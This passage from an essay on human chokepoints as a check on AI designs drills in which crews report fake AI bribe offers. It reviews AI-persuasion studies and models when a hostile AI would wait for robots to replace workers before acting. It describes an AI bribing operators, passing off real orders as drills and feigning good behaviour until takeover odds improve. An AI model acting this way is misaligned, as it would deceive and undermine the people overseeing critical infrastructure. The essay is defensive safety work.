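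The 20-minute mark gives the second room time to support a pause before the pause lapses. The ordinary requests are included because a crew that distrusted everything would do well on the first two tests but be useless at running a plant.

The fake offers are the hardest to arrange. If one worker reports an offer and it goes straight into the shared plan record, the others will recognise theirs as a test. On the rota described earlier, all twelve work a shift within two days, so the outside keeper can hold back the reports for that long. She should hold back only reports that match a sealed list of the fakes, so that any real offer from the AI still goes into the record immediately. People choose the test dates by rolling dice and keep them on paper, since an AI that knew the dates could behave well that week.

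Fake offers can also damage the trust they are meant to test. In December 2020 the web company GoDaddy apologised to its staff after testing them with an email that falsely promised a $650 holiday bonus. A crew should agree at the start of each year to receive fake offers, and the offers shouldn't mention anyone's real debts or sick relatives. Only the keeper should see who failed to report an offer, and nobody should lose pay or a promotion over it.

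An AI might tell a worker that a real order to open a breaker is only a drill. The crew therefore needs a rule that no drill involves changing live equipment on the AI's instructions. In the contradictory-instructions test, the workers stop just before acting, and the orders must be harmless in case someone carries them out.

### What existing drills reveal

North America's electricity industry has held a security exercise called GridEx every two years since 2011. More than 370 organisations took part in November 2025, 48% more than in 2023, according to the American Public Power Association. They practised responding to a coordinated attack by a hostile state. In one scenario, drones targeted a switchyard at a nuclear plant. Utility Dive reports that utilities can detect drones near their sites, but aviation rules bar them from engaging the drones until they are on the ground. An exercise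 could reveal a similar gap in a chokepoint crew if its members noticed a dangerous order at once but nobody on shift had the authority to pause it.

The lessons-learned report, published in March 2026, also recommended better communication between the grid's reliability coordinators and the industry's coordinating council in a large emergency, according to ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says*. Communication was also a concern in 2021, when GridEx VI simulated a widespread loss of landlines and mobile phones and its report called for closer coordination with telecommunications companies, according to HSToday. Drills can find the same kind of weakness repeatedly if nobody has the job of fixing it, so each failed test should end with a named person assigned to fix the problem by a deadline.

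Lessons from GridEx led the US Department of Energy to create a much smaller exercise. It lasts about 15 minutes on average, according to the department's *Connected Under Pressure* (2026). Its guide, *2026 Resilient Communications Drill* (2026), suggests that each organisation use at least two backup systems to contact at least two others. Participants can make the drill harder by giving their staff no notice or by ruling out the internet. In the guide's sample worksheet, a fictional gas company can't reach the state's emergency centre because it has the wrong contact details. The guide also advises against listing a backup system that nobody is equipped and trained to use. A crew with two satellite phones should therefore check that the night shift knows the PIN.

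These exercises mostly concern attacks from outside, where everyone at the utility is on the same side. The Energy Department's Liberty Eclipse exercise comes closer to testing a chokepoint because it has a live opponent. On Plum Island, off New York, utility teams defend equipment much like their own against a red team, a group that plays the attacker. The red team spends months designing its attacks, which range from clumsy to stealthy, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *On Plum Island, DOE Trains Utilities, Protection Teams to Defend the Grid*. A red team for a chokepoint crew could include a psychologist, a former colleague who knows the site, and a language model from another developer to help write the offers.

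The closest precedent for testing individuals is simulated phishing, in which companies send their own staff fake scam emails. At UC San Diego Health, researchers ran ten such campaigns over eight months with more than 19,500 employees. Training lowered the failure rate by less than two percentage points. ETH Zurich researchers followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that showing training material to people who had clicked didn't make them more resistant. But employees kept reporting suspicious emails throughout the trial, quickly and accurately enough to help the company detect new attacks.

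That second finding is encouraging for a chokepoint, because a crew doesn't need every member to resist. If the AI approaches three people and one reports it, the others can find out. Drills may therefore be more useful for practicing reporting than for making people immune to offers.

The benefits of training also fade. After a phishing programme at a German public agency, staff were still better at spotting fake emails four months later, but not after six. If the benefits of practising with private offers fade as quickly, a crew needs a drill about every four months. US grid standards require much less frequent tests of incident response plans, at least every 15 months under one standard and every 36 under another, as Graham notes in *GridEx VIII*. Those intervals may be short enough to keep a plan up to date but too long to maintain a skill that fades within six months.

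### How a result changes the design

A single drill with twelve people gives a rough answer. If each worker had only a 50% chance of reporting an offer, the crew would still have a 7% chance of passing by luck, with nine or more reports. Over three drills a year, its chance of reaching 27 reports out of 36 would be only 0.2%, assuming each report is independent.

Suppose only six of the twelve report the offer. If each worker has a 50% chance of reporting, an AI that needs three approvals has a 12.5% chance of approaching three people without anyone reporting it. Requiring all five voters to approve would lower that to 3%, but by the earlier calculation it would also block nearly a quarter of legitimate requests.

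The risk is much greater if the same six people stay silent every time. An AI that learned who they were could approach three of them without risk of being reported, and requiring five approvals wouldn't help. The keeper should compare names across drills and speak to the silent workers privately. Some may have found the form too long, which a one-line card would fix. Others may have been afraid of looking disloyal to the company. A few may have thought the offer was fair, in which case the crew needs to discuss its pledge before changing any equipment or thresholds.

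Slow contact needs a different remedy. If the two control rooms take 45 minutes to reach each other on the backup line, a worker's pause will lapse before anyone can support it. It would be better to find out first whether a flat battery or a missing phone number caused the delay. Extending the pause to an hour would also give the crew enough time, but it would double the time lost to every false alarm.

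Too many wrongful refusals can make a threshold unworkable. If the drills show that each operator wrongly refuses 15% of legitimate requests, a rule requiring four approvals out of five would block about 16% of them, up from 2.3% at the 5% refusal rate assumed earlier. A rule requiring three would block 2.7%. The site could switch to three approvals and add a manual gauge reading, then return to four when the crew has had more practice at telling legitimate requests from illegitimate ones.

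### How persuasive the opponent may be

An all-human red team will probably be less persuasive than the AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence, from four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for around 14 minutes with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral.

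The researchers tried to make the human side as strong as they could. They held a four-round tournament to find the most persuasive members of the public and recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win £1,000.

| Persuader | Average shift in opinion compared with the control group, in percentage points |
|---|---|
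| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching with the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 to 14 |

Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to various groups of humans. These figures are useful for stress-testing the approval threshold, although agreeing with a policy is much easier than approving something dangerous. If five operators decided separately and a persuader needed to win over three, a 24 to 34% chance with each operator would give it a 9 to 22% chance of success. A 48% chance with each would give it a 46% chance of success, so a moderate advantage with each operator becomes a large one over the group.

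The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. A simple safeguard might therefore be to limit the AI to one message of about 50 words every minute and a half while someone is deciding on a critical action. The AI would still argue as well as a coached champion, and it could get around the limit by starting its campaign days earlier, so the limit helps only with last-minute pressure.

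Workers are unlikely to sense when the AI is lying. People's suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Knowing more about the topic reduced the AI's advantage over humans only from 7.0 to 5.4 points.

When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is less reassuring in a workplace, where the AI can repeat its arguments every shift.

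Persuading people to act may be a separate problem from changing their minds. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which an AI tried to get 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. So a questionnaire about trust in the AI would be a poor substitute for a drill that records what workers do. The workers most at risk may be those who already partly agree with the AI.

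AI can also affect spending. In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and an AI raised it by 21 pence. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) measured how often 2,012 people chose a sponsored book from a set of five. Between 22% and 61% did, depending on the experimental condition, compared with the 20% expected from random choice.

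Even the largest of these studies leave out much of what matters at a chokepoint. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) covered 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 issues, but it too measured how conversations between one person and an AI affected political opinions. A chokepoint worker may have spoken to the same AI every day for two years, which could make her trust it more or give her time to catch it lying. She also has far more to lose than someone signing a petition. That should make her harder to sway, but the AI can offer her things other than arguments.

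Participants also didn't discuss what they had heard with others before deciding. A colleague who had heard a different story could quickly undo the AI's persuasion, or a persuaded worker could persuade the rest of the crew. A site could run its own test by having a model try to persuade each worker separately to approve a fictional plant change. Half the workers would vote immediately, and the other half would talk to each other first. If talking didn't improve the decisions, the crew would need to change how it holds those conversations.

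### Running the plant without AI

The crew also needs to be able to run the plant safely without the AI. Otherwise the AI can threaten to stop work too, and the crew may give in first.

Skills can fade while everything seems to be going well. In 2022 an AI built by Yokogawa ran part of a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days without human intervention, doing a job that had relied on experienced operators adjusting valves. The plant kept its independent safety systems, which would shut it down in an emergency but couldn't keep it producing if the AI failed and the operators had lost their skills.

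Medicine has some direct evidence of lost skill. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* covered four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22% afterwards. The comparison wasn't randomised, so other changes could explain part of the drop. But the doctors were experienced, and the decline appeared within months.

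A 72-hour run without AI has nine eight-hour shifts. With two of the twelve operators on each shift, two runs a year would give everyone three shifts of practice. Runs should start on a simulator, then move to one cooling loop at a time with the automatic safety systems on. The operators keep their ordinary instruments, alarms and paper procedures, and lose only the AI's recommendations and summaries. If a run shows that nobody remembers the normal pump settings, the operators can write them down before they need them.

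Managers will object that these runs are expensive and risky. A data centre might have to turn away some customers for three days, and operators who are out of practice may cause an accident that the AI would have prevented. Those are good reasons to start small, but they get stronger every year that the site puts off practising. Once a 72-hour run seems too dangerous to try, the crew can no longer credibly refuse the AI.

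After each run, the AI should at first return only as an adviser. The operators keep control for a shift or two and compare its recommendations with what they would have done, which also gives them practice disagreeing with it.

### Does dependence buy time or false assurance?

Some people value human chokepoints as a way to gain time, without claiming that they will last. They argue that an AI can't openly attack the people it still needs, because its power would go off. It has to behave well or recruit accomplices, any of whom might talk. Meanwhile researchers can study capable systems, catch some bad behaviour while it is still small, and learn how to give later systems better aims. On this view, even three or four extra years could be very valuable.

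The opposing view is that nobody will use the time. *Takeover Not Required* appears in an essay series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence, though authors in the series speak for themselves. It argues that an AI won't need to seize infrastructure because people will hand over control gladly. An investment firm that checks each of its AI's trades will lose to one that follows the AI blindly. If a hospital saves 200 lives a week with AI instead of 100, anyone who wants to remove the AI has to explain why 100 patients should die. Every improvement makes the system harder to unplug, and there is never a moment when everyone agrees it has become dangerous.

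According to the essay, people also probably couldn't agree on a shutdown even if they saw the danger. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting the nation's electricity for two minutes in his honour. Critics objected to the cost and the risk to life, and the country instead dimmed its lights voluntarily for one minute. On this account, a chokepoint is dangerous because people take comfort in the operators who could refuse, while the AI remains useful, popular and obeyed, and waits for robots to replace those operators.

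The essay's argument is weaker against a plan that relies on many small refusals than against one that relies on a single large shutdown. A crew that refuses to bypass one emergency stop doesn't need the whole country to agree, and it doesn't have to switch off a hospital's AI. But the argument does apply to the crew's employer, who loses money during every pause and may gladly buy robots that never refuse.

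A simple calculation helps to locate the disagreement. Let p₀ be an AI's chance of success if it acts against people now, and p₁ its chance once robots have replaced the workers, T years from now. Each year there is a probability r that people discover its aims and correct them. An AI that cares only about succeeding will wait if

(1 − r)^T × p₁ > p₀.

In this example, p₀ is 10%, p₁ is 80% and T is five years. If researchers make good use of the time and r is 20%, waiting gives the AI a 26% chance of success. If they do little and r is 2%, waiting gives it a 72% chance. The AI waits in both cases, and the workers see the same well-behaved system. Dependence has deterred an attack for five years both times, but it has improved safety much more in the first case.

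The formula also implies that good alignment research gives a hostile AI a reason to move early, when only the workers stand in its way. With r at 2%, the AI would do better to act now only if its present chance of success were above 72%. With r at 20%, that threshold falls to 26%. The two kinds of protection therefore depend on each other, and a site shouldn't relax its drills because researchers are making progress.

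These numbers are invented, and a real AI might be too uncertain of its chances to reason this way. Still, they suggest that the "false assurance" side is right about what happens by default. Years of peaceful dependence are very weak evidence about the AI's aims, because a patient AI would behave the same way. The "buys time" side is right that delay has value if somebody has a programme of work to carry out in that time.

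### Signs that a post no longer constrains the AI

People can leave decisions to an AI without permanently losing control of it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people may keep effective rights to decide, alternatives to the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement. The danger comes when these no longer offer a realistic way to regain control. At a chokepoint, a crew can measure most of the warning signs.

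| Sign | How to check it each year | When to worry |
|---|---|---|
| Replacements arrive sooner | Time a stand-in, a new recruit or a robot on the actual job | They could take over before the system fails |
| The site can hold out longer | Work out how long supplies would last at the AI's minimum load | Reserves outlast the time needed to replace the crew |
| Manual skill has gone | Run the plant without AI | Reaching stable control takes longer than it did last year, or managers keep cancelling the run |
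| Nobody uses the authority to refuse | Count pauses and refusals, including small ones | A year passes with none, or the crew approves the fake harmful requests in drills |
| The AI can't be replaced | Ask what it would take to switch to another developer's system | Nobody has a plan, or only the AI could carry it out |
| Fewer people know the job | Count the workers who could run a shift unaided | The number falls and nobody is training |

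A year without refusals could just mean that the AI gave no bad orders, so the refusal count needs to be read together with the results of drills that use fake harmful requests. A crew that refuses nothing in ordinary work but catches the fake requests probably still has real authority to refuse, while a crew that approves those too has that authority only formally.

Replacement time deserves the closest attention because it can change without anyone at the site doing anything. The data centre in the earlier list could last about three weeks without its six high-voltage technicians. If a manufacturer starts selling a robot that can learn the site's switchgear in ten days, the technicians lose most of their leverage the day it goes on sale. This happens even if their employer never buys one and they keep the same jobs, pledge and perfect record in drills.

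The designer should therefore give each post an expiry date. A post counts as a chokepoint for 12 months after the crew last passed its tests and someone outside the AI's control last checked the replacement time. After that, regulators and AI developers should stop counting it as a safeguard until somebody repeats both. A post that fails can sometimes recover, for example if the site cuts its fuel reserve from 30 days to two or the crew relearns manual control. If the robots can do the work, drills won't restore the crew's leverage, and the site has to rely on protections that don't depend on the AI needing people.
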